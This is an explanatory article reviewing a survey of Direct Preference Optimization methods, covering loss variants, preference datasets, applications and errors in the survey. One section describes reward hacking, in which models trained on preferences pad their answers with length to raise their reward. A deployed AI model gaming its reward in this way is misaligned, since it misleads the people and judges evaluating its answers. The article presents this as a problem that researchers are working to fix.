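# The survey of Direct Preference Optimization by Xiao and colleagues (2024, revised 2025 and 2026)

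## How does the survey sort the variants of DPO?

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) is a way of training a language model on preference pairs. Each pair is a prompt with two answers, one marked as better (chosen) and one as worse (rejected). DPO usually follows supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example answers. An older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), first fits a separate reward model to people's preferences and then trains the language model to score well on it. DPO skips the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning, and trains the language model on the pairs directly by minimising a single formula, called the loss. Both methods keep the model from straying too far from a frozen copy of its starting version, called the reference model. A number called β sets how strongly they penalise departures from it.

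Researchers have since proposed many variants of DPO. *A Comprehensive Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reviews them, along with the datasets and applications. Its authors posted it in October 2024 and revised it in July 2025 and again in 2026. They sort the literature by research question, numbered RQ0 to RQ6 in the 2026 revision. RQ0 compares DPO with RLHF. Each of the others concerns a weakness of DPO or a setting that researchers have varied, and a method is listed under the weakness its inventors set out to fix. Because the survey doesn't sort methods by the mathematical form of their losses, formulas that differ by a single term can appear under different questions, and the same formula can appear under two.

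Some notation makes the losses easier to compare. π(y) is the probability that the trained model gives to an answer y. r(y) is the implicit reward of that answer: β times the logarithm of the ratio between π(y) and the answer's probability under the reference model. σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. On one preference pair the DPO loss is

−log σ( r(chosen) − r(rejected) )

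For a pair with a short chosen answer and a long rejected one, where r(chosen) is 0.3 higher than r(rejected), the DPO loss is about 0.55. The loss keeps falling as the gap widens but never reaches zero.

### What DPO saves, and what its implicit reward costs (RQ0 and RQ1)

The case for DPO under RQ0 is largely that it takes less memory and time than RLHF. Supervised fine-tuning shows a model only good answers, so the model learns nothing from bad ones. RLHF uses both, but its usual form, built on the reinforcement learning algorithm PPO, keeps four models in memory: the model in training, the reference model, the reward model and a critic, which estimates how much reward an unfinished answer will earn. DPO needs only the first two. Xiao and colleagues give these counts in a table comparing the two approaches. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) point out in *KTO* that RLHF is also slow,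 largely because the model has to write new answers throughout training.

DPO has no separate reward model, so the language model's own probabilities serve as an implicit reward, and RQ1 is about how well they score answers. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced the method, left this open for data unlike the training pairs, though its early results looked similar to PPO's. Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) tested it more fully in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*. They trained explicit reward models and DPO models on the same pairs, starting from three language models of 2 to 7 billion parameters, and counted how often each ranked the chosen answer above the rejected one. The explicit reward model was more accurate in 52% of the experiments on held-out pairs from the training source, and in over 90% on pairs from other sources. Across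 five out-of-distribution settings, where the test pairs were unlike the training data, the implicit reward lost 3% in accuracy on average, a figure Xiao and colleagues report correctly, and 7% at most.

The gap is small but very consistent. It also persisted when Lin and colleagues varied one thing at a time, either keeping the prompts and changing the model that wrote the answers, or moving from Reddit posts to news articles. Their data cover English chat, instructions and summaries, so they did not test code or mathematics.

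One cause is the loss itself. Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, start from DPO's assumption that the chance of preferring one answer to another depends on the difference between their rewards. If one answer wins every recorded comparison, only an infinite difference fits the data. The best policy under DPO (a policy is the set of probabilities that a model gives to possible answers) then gives the losing answer a probability of zero whatever the value of β. This can happen even when people disagree, since an answer that 80% of people prefer will win three votes out of three about half the time. They argue that RLHF is less affected because in practice its reward model never fits the data perfectly, which keeps the policy close to the reference model.

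Their remedy, Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), sets a finite target for the gap. In the survey's notation the loss is

( r(chosen) − r(rejected) − ½ )²

The pair above gives (0.3 − 0.5)² = 0.04. The loss reaches zero at a gap of 0.5 and rises beyond it, so training doesn't keep pushing the two answers apart. The original paper uses τ instead of β, measures the gap before multiplying by β, and writes the target as 1/(2τ). This is the same loss up to a constant factor. Another survey, *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), writes it as Xiao and colleagues do. Xiao and colleagues call the loss a "bounded" squared error, which is imprecise because the error can grow without limit, even though the target is finite.

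When there are two possible answers and one is always preferred, DPO ends up putting all the probability on the preferred answer. IPO gives that answer a probability of σ(1/(2τ)), which is 0.62 for τ = 1 and approaches 0.5 as τ grows. The experiments in Azar and colleagues are all similarly small, with three or four abstract actions and no language model. They make the mechanism clear but give little evidence of how much it matters in a real training run.

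### Feedback other than whole-answer pairs (RQ2)

Preference pairs are expensive to collect, and they show which answer is better but not where the worse one went wrong or whether either is good. The methods under RQ2 therefore change the form of the feedback.

KTO, named after the psychologists Kahneman and Tversky, needs only single answers marked good or bad. Its loss is

−λ₁ σ( r(y) − z ) for a good answer, and −λ₂ σ( z − r(y) ) for a bad one.

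Here z is a baseline, an estimate of how far the trained model as a whole has drifted from the reference model. The two weights λ₁ and λ₂ let a developer count bad answers more heavily than good ones, as people tend to weigh losses more heavily than gains. Ethayarajh and colleagues broke n preference pairs into 2n separately labelled answers and found that KTO matched or beat DPO at sizes from 1 to 30 billion parameters. This surprised them, because they had expected KTO to need more data to make up for the weaker signal. KTO could also match DPO with up to 90% fewer good answers. They argue, however, that no single loss is best everywhere. KTO has stayed in use because it tolerates lopsided data. *MR-Align* (2025), a method for making reasoning models more factual, builds on KTO and lists robustness to label imbalance among its merits.

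Step-DPO changes the size of the unit. A long solution to a mathematics problem may be sound for six lines and wrong in the seventh, and ordinary DPO then pushes down all seven together. Step-DPO keeps the correct opening and compares two candidates for the next step:

−log σ( r(correct step) − r(wrong step) )

Each r now covers one step, given the prompt and the steps before it. *Full-Step-DPO* (2025) confirms the survey's account that only the first wrong step enters the loss, but itself gives every step its own reward.

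To find that step, the original method relies on a stronger language model to tell right steps from wrong ones, according to *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025). *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), which uses Step-DPO as one stage of a longer pipeline, trains a separate model to judge steps. That model counts a step as correct if sampled continuations from it (at least eight) are consistent with a correct final answer. Preparing the data therefore offsets part of the saving from RQ0.

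The last repair under RQ2 is a single extra term. DPO's loss depends only on the difference between two rewards. A gap of 0.3 costs 0.55 when the rewards are 0.2 and −0.1, and it costs 0.55 when they are −0.2 and −0.5, even though in the second case the chosen answer has become less probable than it was before training. This does happen. *A Survey on Large Language Models for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) cites theoretical work showing that DPO lowers the probability of rejected answers faster than it raises that of chosen ones. Several methods therefore add a likelihood term:

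DPO loss − λ log π(chosen)

The term rewards the model directly for giving the chosen answer a high probability. *RbtAct* (2026), which trains a model to write useful peer-review comments, still uses this same combination with a small λ. Xiao and colleagues classify the term under feedback, as a mix of relative and absolute signals. That is defensible, but the same term also appears in methods that they place in other categories.

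### β and the dispute over the reference model (RQ3)

β decides how closely the trained model must stay to the reference model, and the right value is hard to guess. Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024), in *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, trained two 7-billion-parameter models at five values of β and scored them on AlpacaEval 2, where GPT-4 compares a model's answers with those of a fixed opponent and the scoring corrects for length. Two well-known earlier recipes had used 0.1. The Mistral model scored 14.03 at that value, 16.25 at 0.01 and 12.36 at 0.005. The Tulu 2 model peaked earlier, at 0.02, and produced degenerate text at 0.005. The best value thus sits close to the edge of collapse, and the edge is in a different place for each model.

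β-DPO answers this by letting β move during training:

β = β₀ ( 1 + α (M − M₀) )

M is the current reward gap, M₀ is a baseline gap and α is the strength of the adjustment. For the worked pair, M is 0.3. With M₀ = 0.1 and α = 0.5, the coefficient rises by 10%, so the model has to stay a little closer to the reference on that pair. Xiao and colleagues describe the adjustment as made per batch, but the formula they print is for a single pair.

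Other researchers prefer to drop the reference model, which frees the memory it takes up. This also removes a mismatch between DPO's implicit reward and the trained model's probabilities. The implicit reward measures change relative to the reference model, so it can rank a pair correctly while the trained model still gives the rejected answer a higher probability. In experiments by Liu and colleagues with the Mistral model at β = 0.1, the implicit reward ranked 71.8% of validation pairs correctly, while the model's plain probabilities ranked 49.5% correctly. IPO has the same problem. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) proves that even a loss of zero leaves the two answers in the wrong order if the reference model favours the rejected one by more than IPO's target margin.

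Three methods without a reference model recur in the survey. Contrastive Preference Optimization (CPO) puts plain log-probabilities where DPO has rewards, and adds the likelihood term from RQ2 to keep the model in place:

−log σ( β log π(chosen) − β log π(rejected) ) − log π(chosen)

ORPO and SimPO work with averages. Write m(y) for the log-probability of an answer divided by its number of tokens, the word fragments that a model produces one at a time. ORPO folds preference training into supervised fine-tuning, with a penalty on the rejected answer's odds:

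−m(chosen) − λ log σ( log odds(chosen) − log odds(rejected) )

The odds are p/(1 − p), where p is the exponential of m. SimPO uses the average itself as the reward and demands a margin γ:

−log σ( β m(chosen) − β m(rejected) − γ )

The other half of the study by Liu and colleagues provides contrary evidence. They trained the Mistral model on the log-probability loss alone, which is CPO's loss without the likelihood term, and searched for the best β. The resulting model scored 12.84, compared with 16.25 for DPO, and its answers were about twice as long on average (745 against 359). ORPO had scored 14.7 in a comparable setting. ORPO's reported advantage over DPO came from a comparison with a DPO model trained at β = 0.1, and the advantage disappeared once DPO had a better β.

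Xiao and colleagues conclude from this that the reference model is necessary and that models degenerate badly without it, which overstates the results. The version without a reference model still improved a good deal on its starting point, which scored 7.57, and its plain probabilities ranked more pairs correctly than DPO's did (69.7% against 60.5%). The Tulu 2 model that degenerated did have a reference model, but its β was too small. Liu and colleagues also didn't train CPO or SimPO, which both replace the reference model with something else, so their controlled comparison tests only the loss with the reference model removed and nothing put in its place. For 7-billion-parameter models and a GPT-4 judge, the comparison does support the claims that a reference model stabilises training and that a badly tuned β can make DPO look worse than its rivals.

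They also tried stronger reference models. The Mistral model reached 20.25 when its reference was a more capable model from the same family. With that same reference, the Tulu 2 model ended at 7.85, below where it had started. Xiao and colleagues also cover TR-DPO, a middle course that keeps a reference model but updates it during training.

### Fresh answers during training (RQ4)

Standard DPO is offline, meaning the preference pairs stay fixed while the model changes, and after a while they no longer resemble what the model writes. Xiao and colleagues cite Tang and colleagues (2024) for a gap in performance between offline methods and online ones, which collect new pairs from the model as it learns. Part of the reason is that a fixed dataset has no information about answers it does not contain, and a better loss does not fix that. Suppose three answers are possible and the pairs cover only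 two. IPO then determines the ratio between the probabilities of those two but does not fix the probability of the third, so infinitely many policies minimise the loss, as Azar and colleagues note in their appendix. *The Importance of Online Data* (2024) uses a similar case to prove that the trained model's divergence from the reference model can be unbounded.

Online variants mostly keep the DPO loss and change where the preference pairs come from. The model writes several answers, a judge ranks them, and the next round trains on pairs from that ranking. In self-rewarding training, the model itself grades its answers for relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise, and the grades determine which answer is labeled chosen and which rejected.

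A further experiment by Lin and colleagues shows how much the choice of judge matters. A 2-billion-parameter Gemma model won 5.88% of its AlpacaEval comparisons before preference training and 10.09% after ordinary DPO. After two more rounds on fresh answers, it won 13.86% if an explicit reward model had labelled them and 11.13% if DPO's implicit reward had. Fresh answers helped either way, but the gain was much larger with the separate reward model that DPO was supposed to make unnecessary. The experiment did not cover self-rewarding training, in which the model grades answers by writing out a judgement, without using its probabilities. That method also risks passing the model's blind spots into its own training data.

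### Long answers and lost abilities (RQ5 and RQ6)

RQ5 covers reward hacking, which in this literature mostly means that a model pads its answers to raise its reward, since people and AI judges tend to prefer longer ones. Liu and colleagues saw this begin in DPO training. The token that ends an answer lost more probability than any other common token, and the drop was larger when β was smaller.

SimPO handles length by dividing each answer's log-probability by its number of tokens. In the worked pair, the long rejected answer's average log-probability per token is 0.9 higher than the short chosen answer's. With β = 2 and a margin γ of 1, the number inside σ is 2 × (−0.9) − 1 = −2.8, and the loss is about 2.86. DPO already had this pair in the right order, by 0.3, but SimPO has it in the wrong order because the rejected answer is still more probable per token. The large loss pushes the model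 to reverse that order. R-DPO instead keeps the reference model and adds a penalty on length.

SimPO belongs under two questions, RQ3 because it drops the reference model and RQ5 because of how it treats length. The two changes depend on each other, since a bare log-probability loss doubled the length of the answers in the experiment by Liu and colleagues. Xiao and colleagues discuss SimPO under both questions and print its formula under RQ5. SPIN, in which a model learns to prefer human answers to its own earlier ones, is also split, with its formula under feedback and much of its discussion under online training. The likelihood term introduced under RQ2 stabilises CPO, which falls under RQ3. The questions work better as a list of complaints about DPO than as categories, because some methods fit more than one.

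RQ6 is the alignment tax. A model that has learned to please its raters may do worse on ordinary language tasks, or become overconfident. The simplest remedy in the survey leaves the loss untouched and works on the finished model, by averaging its weights with those from before preference training:

weights = a × (weights after) + (1 − a) × (weights before)

Lowering a from 1 towards 0 gives up some of the reward and recovers some of the lost ability. Xiao and colleagues credit a 2024 paper by Lin and colleagues with showing that this gives a better trade-off between the two. That paper averaged models from before and after RLHF, so applying its result to models trained with DPO is an extrapolation. It is a plausible one, because the averaging doesn't depend on which method produced the weights.

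## Which datasets and applications does it cover, and what does it leave open?

Every method above needs data showing which answers are better. In the 2026 revision, Xiao and colleagues list 39 datasets: 13 human-labelled sets, 22 AI-labelled sets and 4 evaluation benchmarks. The benchmarks are for testing models and reward models, but an earlier version listed them among the other two groups, which made it easy to mistake them for training data.

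### Who decides which answer is better

HH-RLHF, from the AI company Anthropic, is the simplest dataset. A person reads two replies in a dialogue and chooses the more helpful and harmless one. Some labellers tried to draw harmful replies out of the model, so the data also cover requests it should refuse. Each choice gives one preference pair, with no record of how much better the chosen reply was.

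In UltraFeedback, various language models write four answers to each prompt, and GPT-4, rather than a person, rates each answer for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. DPO can't use ratings directly, so developers have to turn them into pairs, for example by choosing the answer with the highest average rating and one of the others. Developers who report using UltraFeedback may therefore have trained on quite different pairs.

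RLAIF-V is for models that describe images. An AI model breaks each description into small claims and checks them against the picture. For "a brown dog asleep on a red sofa", it would judge separately whether there is a dog, whether the dog is asleep and whether the sofa is red. A description with fewer false claims can serve as the chosen answer. Checking a single claim is easier than grading a whole answer, which is what the judge does in UltraFeedback.

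The datasets range from 522 rows to more than 10 million, but the rows don't all hold the same thing.

| Dataset | Rows | Who judges | What a row holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tldr-preference-dpo | 522 | AI models | A pair of short summaries |
| RLAIF-V | 33,835 | AI model | A pair of image descriptions |
| UltraFeedback | 63,967 | GPT-4 | Four rated answers |
| HH-RLHF | 169,352 | Hired labellers | A pair of replies |
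| Nectar | 182,954 | GPT-4 | Seven ranked answers |
| SHP | 385,563 | Reddit users, by voting | A pair of comments |
| Stack Exchange Preference | 10,741,532 | Site users, by voting | Scored answers |

Each row of Nectar ranks seven answers, which gives 21 pairs, so Nectar holds far more comparisons than HH-RLHF even though the two have similar numbers of rows. Xiao and colleagues are also inconsistent in how they separate human from AI labels. They list the Stack Exchange set under AI labels, although its scores come from users' votes, as do those of SHP, which they list under human labels.

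### Which open dataset works best

The survey's table does not show how good a model each dataset produces. Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) compared five open datasets in *When Data is the Algorithm*, presented at the ICLR conference in 2026. They ran DPO with the same settings on eight models of 1 to 8 billion parameters and averaged the scores on 14 benchmarks. TuluDPO, the largest dataset with about 270,000 pairs, gave the highest average for every model. It raised the average of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model from 50.1 to 54.0, while HelpSteer raised it only to 50.4. Three of the five datasets left SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, slightly worse than before DPO. Xiao and colleagues list UltraFeedback and HelpSteer but not TuluDPO.

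Djuhera and colleagues also scored every pair with a separate reward model. In four of the five datasets, the reward model scored the chosen answer higher in only 70–80% of pairs. Some of the disagreements must be the reward model's mistakes, though a second reward model gave similar results. The fifth dataset, which contains only code, had fewer disagreements, perhaps because a syntax error is easier to spot than a slightly worse explanation.

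They then tried to build a better mixture, first keeping only pairs with well-written prompts in which the reward model also scored the preferred response higher. Training the Llama model on the resulting 170,000 pairs gave an average score of 54.2, barely above TuluDPO's 54.0, and worse results on code and instruction-following. The filter had removed many of the prompts that ask for information or reasoning. Adding 17,000 pairs on mathematics and code, and then 3,000 information and reasoning pairs with slightly weaker prompts, raised the average to 56.0. This final set, UltraMix, is 30% smaller than TuluDPO and outperformed it on all eight models.

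So the size of a dataset alone doesn't determine how useful it is. The study's 14 benchmarks test knowledge, reasoning, mathematics, code and how well a model follows explicit instructions, but none of them measures which answers people prefer. This makes the study a good guide to which preference data make a model more capable, but a much weaker guide to which data make people like its answers more.

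### Applications, from chatbots to proteins

For text, the survey's main examples are two model families from 2024, Meta's Llama 3 and Alibaba's Qwen2. The Llama 3 team left formatting tokens, such as the one that ends an answer, out of the DPO loss. These tokens occur in both answers of a pair, so the loss would push their probability up and down at the same time. The team also added the likelihood term from RQ2, with a weight λ of 0.2. Qwen2's developers kept closer to the original loss but changed the data. They trained the model first on a fixed set of pairs, then online on new answers ranked by a reward model.

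More specialized applications mostly need a new way to choose the better answer. Code-Optimise, for example, pairs programs that pass their tests with programs that fail, and fast programs with slow ones. Researchers working on factual accuracy choose the answer with the higher estimated truthfulness.

Vision-language models often describe things that are not in the picture, and several groups have used DPO to reduce these errors. One group produced rejected answers by distorting the image until the model made mistakes. Another collected corrections to individual segments of a description, so that the loss could give more weight to the words that were wrong. A method from Xiao and Gan, two of the survey's authors, scores each rejected description by how serious its errors are.

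Image generators need a change to the mathematics. A diffusion model makes a picture by removing noise in many small steps, and nobody can easily compute the probability of the finished picture, which the DPO loss requires. Diffusion-DPO uses a bound on that probability instead. In practice, the bound depends on how accurately the model predicts the noise in a picture. If gain(y) is the amount by which the trained model's prediction error on picture y is lower than the reference model's, the loss has the familiar form

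−log σ( β gain(chosen) − β gain(rejected) )

with a constant and a weight for the noise level absorbed into β. The model learns to denoise the preferred picture better, relative to the reference model, than the other one. One reward thus covers the whole denoising process, and a later method gives more weight to the early steps.

The same idea needs less adaptation in other fields. Speech researchers have used DPO to make synthetic voices express the right emotion. They have also used it to make chatbot answers better suited to listening, with 20,000 preferences from people who heard both versions. ProteinDPO trains a protein model to favor variants that make a given structure more stable. For language agents, which act over many turns, newer versions of DPO compare whole sequences of actions or only the decisive part of a conversation. Robotics researchers have applied preference training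 to physical actions.

### DPO in the models of 2025 and 2026

Llama 3 and Qwen2 are now old, and many newer recipes give DPO a smaller part. The main addition is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks each answer, for instance by running code against tests. But *WildTrace* (2026), a study of how to detect training data, still names SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning as the three key parts of modern training after pretraining. The Allen Institute for AI used all three in that order for two generations of its open models, described in *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) and *Olmo 3* (2025).

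The model in *Thomson* (2026) went through two DPO stages, one on a broad mix of preferences and one on long agent tasks. Its developers chose DPO as a cheaper way to prepare the model for reinforcement learning, and skipped a separate SFT stage because the earlier training data already included similar examples. *Limite 1B* (2026) describes a much lighter use of DPO, with a single pass over about 18,000 pairs after the model had learned from a larger model. This version uses a β of 5 and averages the log-ratio over the tokens of an answer, whereas ordinary DPO sums it. For a 300-token answer, its β therefore works like an ordinary β of about 0.017, which is within the range of 0.01 to 0.1 discussed earlier.

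Nvidia's recent Nemotron 3 models do not use DPO as a main training stage. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes SFT followed by reinforcement learning in many environments and then RLHF, with DPO only in a side experiment on 2,000 tasks to stop invented tool calls. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) has similar reinforcement learning stages, plus one for software engineering, and *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) adds distillation from several specialised teacher models. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) also describes going from SFT straight to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. A program could check the answer to every prompt, so training needed no reward model, whose errors might have misled it.

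*What Broke & Why* (2026), a book of practical lessons, explains this split by arguing that preference tuning shapes taste well but correctness poorly, so developers of reasoning models and agents often skip it. These reports fit that explanation, but they come from developers who publish their recipes. Most companies with leading models do not disclose their preference data, as Djuhera and colleagues point out, so DPO's role in those models is harder to judge.

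### Better feedback

Xiao and colleagues sort the open challenges into feedback, generalisation and new uses. They list three problems with feedback. First, AI annotators limit the quality of the labels, and people will find it harder to judge answers as models improve. Second, most feedback comes from a single source, either people or an AI model. Third, most feedback applies to whole answers, and finer feedback is confined to specialised tasks.

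The *Olmo 3* team built preference pairs for its reasoning model without an annotator. For each of 200,000 prompts, a model with 32 billion parameters wrote the chosen answer and one with 0.6 billion wrote the rejected answer. The team didn't compare the answers because the larger model's is usually better. This method, called delta learning, is based on the idea that the difference between two answers matters more than the quality of either. In a test on a 7-billion-parameter model, further SFT on the chosen answers alone lowered the average score from 70.3 to 64.5, while DPO on the pairs raised it to 72.9.

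This result makes preference data very easy to produce, but it doesn't solve the problem of oversight. The model that wrote the chosen answers scored 83.2, well above the model in training, and the experiment doesn't show what to do when no stronger model is available.

Feedback from several sources has advanced mainly in reinforcement learning. In the final stage of Olmo 3's training, one program compares mathematical results with a reference answer, another runs code, and a third checks whether an answer obeys constraints in the prompt. A language model grades ordinary chat. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) covers another approach, judging answers against a written list of criteria. Within DPO, finer feedback has progressed most in mathematics, through the step-level methods described earlier. Xiao and colleagues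 already saw finer feedback as confined to specialised areas, including mathematics.

### Better generalisation

The second group starts from online training, where fresh answers improve a DPO model for a few rounds before the gains level off. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026), a survey of training methods, suggests that preference training on existing data has limits because it changes the relative probability of things the model can already do, and may over-polish style while failures in the model's own attempts persist. More preference data doesn't always help. The Olmo 3 team had to tune the amount because stopping early gave better results.

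Some newer methods choose the data more carefully. ActiveDPO, which the 2026 revision covers, tries to select the pairs from which the current model will learn most. OPTune, from 2024, regenerates only low-reward answers, since generation takes up about 70% of training time. These methods make each round faster or more informative, but that doesn't show that the gains continue.

DPO also treats every preference as equally strong, even when the annotator recorded how clear it was. A 2026 method covered in the revision penalises confident updates on weak preferences, which also addresses the overconfidence that DPO can cause. Djuhera and colleagues found that many HelpSteer pairs contain two answers of nearly equal quality, which suggests that preference strength matters in practice.

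The last problem is that a reward model relies on what it learned in training and cannot look anything up. Researchers now train judges that use tools, and Olmo 3's training uses code tests as a reward. In both cases the judgement comes from outside the model being trained, so Xiao and colleagues' question of how to build outside knowledge into DPO's implicit reward remains open. The practical alternative is to use the tools earlier, when choosing the preference pairs.

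### New uses and the turn to checked answers

Xiao and colleagues named three areas where they expected DPO to spread, including mixed-modal models and video generation. DPO should suit mixed-modal models without much change because they turn text and images into one stream of tokens. The direct use of DPO in video generation was largely unexplored in 2024, and they hoped it would reduce unsafe content and violations of physical laws. The 2026 revision adds some groundwork in related areas, including a 2025 multimodal preference dataset of 236,000 rows and a 2025 method for generating human motion from text.

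The third area was reasoning, and here the field mostly went another way. OpenAI's o1 had just shown in 2024 how much a model could gain from long reasoning before it answers, and Xiao and colleagues thought a variant of DPO might reward correct chains of thought. Most developers turned to verifiable rewards instead. The objective, as *DéjàQ* (2026) sets it out, is to maximise

average of c(y) − β × (divergence from the reference model)

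where c(y) is 1 if the program accepts answer y and 0 if it does not. β does the same job as in DPO, though some developers, including the Olmo 3 team, drop the second term. The common algorithm for this, GRPO, samples several answers to one prompt and scores each against the group's average. In Olmo 3's version, if two of eight answers are correct, the average is 0.25. Each correct answer then scores 0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. If all eight are wrong, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt.

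Reinforcement learning therefore needs a model that already succeeds some of the time. *What Broke & Why* describes a model whose search queries were so malformed that every attempt failed, until a short round of SFT produced a few successes to build on. DPO can do similar preparatory work, and the Olmo 3 team measured how much it adds. On their 7-billion-parameter model, the average scores were:

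| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| SFT | 70.1 |
| SFT, then DPO | 72.7 |
| SFT, then verifiable rewards | 71.9 |
| SFT, then DPO, then verifiable rewards | 74.1 |

The two methods also helped with different things. DPO lowered the score on IFEval, which tests how well a model follows precise instructions, from 77.9 to 75.9, and the later reinforcement learning raised it to 82.3. Each figure comes from a single run, with 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning. The team's 32-billion-parameter model was still improving after 2,300 steps, so a longer run might narrow the advantage of starting with DPO. A longer run would also take a lot of computing power. Training the larger model took 20 machines to generate answers and 8 to update the model from them, and those 8 were idle 75% of the time.

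## How accurate is the survey, and how has it been used?

Xiao and colleagues ran no experiments. They collected results from other people's papers, up to September 2025 in the latest revision, and favoured peer-reviewed and high-impact work. They give no search protocol and don't list the databases, the search terms or the number of papers they read and rejected. The survey is limited as evidence about which variant is best, because it has no experiments, and about gaps in the research, because it has no search protocol.

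### What a review without experiments can't settle

Most variants come with evidence that they beat DPO, usually from their inventors. TR-DPO outperformed DPO on dialogue and summaries. Pairwise Cringe Optimization, which adapts a loss for good and bad labels to preference pairs, outperformed DPO when both ran over several rounds. These results don't show whether TR-DPO or Pairwise Cringe Optimization is better, because the comparisons share only DPO as a baseline, and even that baseline differs, since DPO's score depends heavily on β, as the case of ORPO showed. Inventors also have little reason to publish a variant that didn't beat DPO.

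For example, the survey covers four methods for shortening answers. R-DPO penalizes length, and SimPO averages log-probabilities over tokens. LIFT-DPO writes length limits into the prompts and treats a previously preferred answer as rejected if it exceeds the limit. LD-DPO tries to separate the preference for length from the other preferences in a pair. Xiao and colleagues report each method with its inventors' conclusions, so a developer can't tell from the survey which one shortens answers most for the least loss of quality.

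The lack of a search protocol matters most where the survey reports that nobody has done something. Under RQ1, Xiao and colleagues write that strategies for improving DPO's out-of-distribution generalisation "remain unexplored", and the sentence is still in the 2026 revision. Such strategies have been explored, though they have not necessarily solved the problem. Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025) had already described several in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*. One replaces the usual divergence penalty with a more aggressive one, to stop the model from over-optimising. Another, SRPO, sets up training as a min-max problem so that the solution depends less on the training tasks. Two paragraphs after calling such strategies unexplored, the revision itself describes VPO, which adds a term to the DPO loss that, in offline training, suppresses overfitting by rewarding consistency with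 trusted data.

### A wrong sign and some inconsistent counts

Several details are correct, including the accuracy losses under RQ1 and the formula for IPO. The survey's formula for RRHF, which trains on several ranked answers at once, matches the one Liu, Fang and colleagues give, except that theirs puts an adjustable weight on one term.

The R-DPO formula is wrong. This method, from *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024), adds a price for length to the objective of RLHF, which is to earn a high reward without straying far from the reference model. Let u(y) be the reward behind the annotators' choices and |y| the length of an answer in tokens. Training should then maximise

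average of u(y) − α|y| − β × (divergence from the reference model)

where α is positive and sets the price of one token. The best policy multiplies the reference model's probability for y by exp( (u(y) − α|y|) / β ) and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Taking logarithms and solving for u gives

u(y) = r(y) + α|y| + constant

where r(y) is the implicit reward and the constant is the same for every answer to a prompt. The annotators' choices depend on the difference between two values of u, so the constant cancels and the loss is

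−log σ( r(chosen) − r(rejected) + α( |chosen| − |rejected| ) )

Xiao and colleagues print a minus sign before the length term in the loss, and the 2026 revision still has it. The sign should be a plus. The mistake is easy to make because a penalty sounds like something to subtract, but the implicit reward already includes the length penalty. The annotators didn't apply that penalty, so the loss has to add it back to model their choices.

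The sign determines whether training favours shorter or longer answers. Suppose a chosen answer has 100 tokens, the rejected one has 300, the reward gap is 0.3 and α is 0.001. With the plus sign, the number inside σ is 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1 and the loss is about 0.64, compared with 0.55 for DPO, so training pushes harder towards the short answer. With the minus sign, the number is 0.5 and the loss is only 0.47. If the long answer had been the chosen one, the two losses would swap. A developer who copied the printed formula would push the model towards longer answers, the opposite of what R-DPO is for. A negative α would repair the formula, but the table doesn't include that condition.

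The dataset figures also need checking, because some differ between the survey's table and its text. RLAIF-V has 33,835 rows in the table but 83,132 preference pairs in the text, although each row holds one pair. Both numbers are still in the 2026 revision. The Capybara dataset has 7,563 rows in the table and 7,536 conversations in the text, which looks like two swapped digits. A set of database queries has 259,326 rows in the table and "around 200,000" pairs in the text.

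Some mismatches aren't mistakes, because the table counts rows throughout while the text sometimes counts comparisons. VLFeedback, a dataset for models that read images, has 80,258 rows but more than 380,000 comparisons, because each row holds four answers. Anyone choosing a dataset by its size is better off checking the dataset's own page.

### A second survey of the same field

The survey by Liu, Fang and colleagues appeared in March 2025, five months after the first version of Xiao and colleagues' survey. Liu, Fang and colleagues sort methods into four categories by the part of DPO they change. Data strategy covers which preferences go into training and in what form. Learning framework covers how the model gets its data and the goals it is trained toward. Constraint mechanism covers the reference model and the penalty for diverging from it, and model property covers side effects such as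 long answers and the alignment tax.

Liu, Fang and colleagues cite the earlier survey but criticise its organisation. They argue that sorting by "isolated research questions" helps identify problems but "fragments the methodological connections".

| Method | Place among the research questions | Place in the 2025 scheme |
|---|---|---|
| KTO | Feedback (RQ2) | Data strategy, as feedback on single answers |
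| β-DPO | β and the reference model (RQ3) | Data strategy, as a matter of data quality |
| TR-DPO | β and the reference model (RQ3) | Constraint mechanism, as a changing reference model |
| sDPO | Online training (RQ4) | Data strategy, learning framework and constraint mechanism |
| SimPO | RQ3 and reward hacking (RQ5) | Constraint mechanism and model property |

The criticism is fair for TR-DPO and sDPO. Both update the reference model during training. sDPO does this by splitting the preference data into parts and training on them in turn, each time with the latest model as the new reference. Despite this similarity, the survey's division by research question separates the two methods. It also separates β-DPO from a method that weights each pair by how much better its chosen answer is. Both use the size of the reward gap to decide how to treat the data, but Xiao and colleagues discuss the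 weighting method under online training.

The newer scheme also has overlaps. sDPO appears under three of its four headings and SimPO under two. Many of these methods change more than one thing, so any scheme that sorts by a single feature will put some of them under more than one heading.

The survey by Liu, Fang and colleagues also has separate headings for three topics that get no research question of their own in the older survey. The first is wrong labels. PerpCorrect, for example, trains a small model on clean and noisy data and uses the probability it assigns to the answers to find mislabelled pairs. The second is active learning, in which annotators label only the most informative pairs. In ADPO, for instance, people label the pairs on which the model is unsure, and the model labels the rest. The third is the choice of divergence. DPO's usual divergence penalty tends to make answers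 less varied, and f-DPO uses alternatives that preserve more variety.

Xiao and colleagues cover datasets and applications much more fully than the rival survey, which lists 10 datasets and 15 benchmarks and has three short subsections on applications. The rival survey's table also contains errors. For example, it gives AI as the source of Anthropic's helpful and harmless dialogues, although hired workers chose between the replies.

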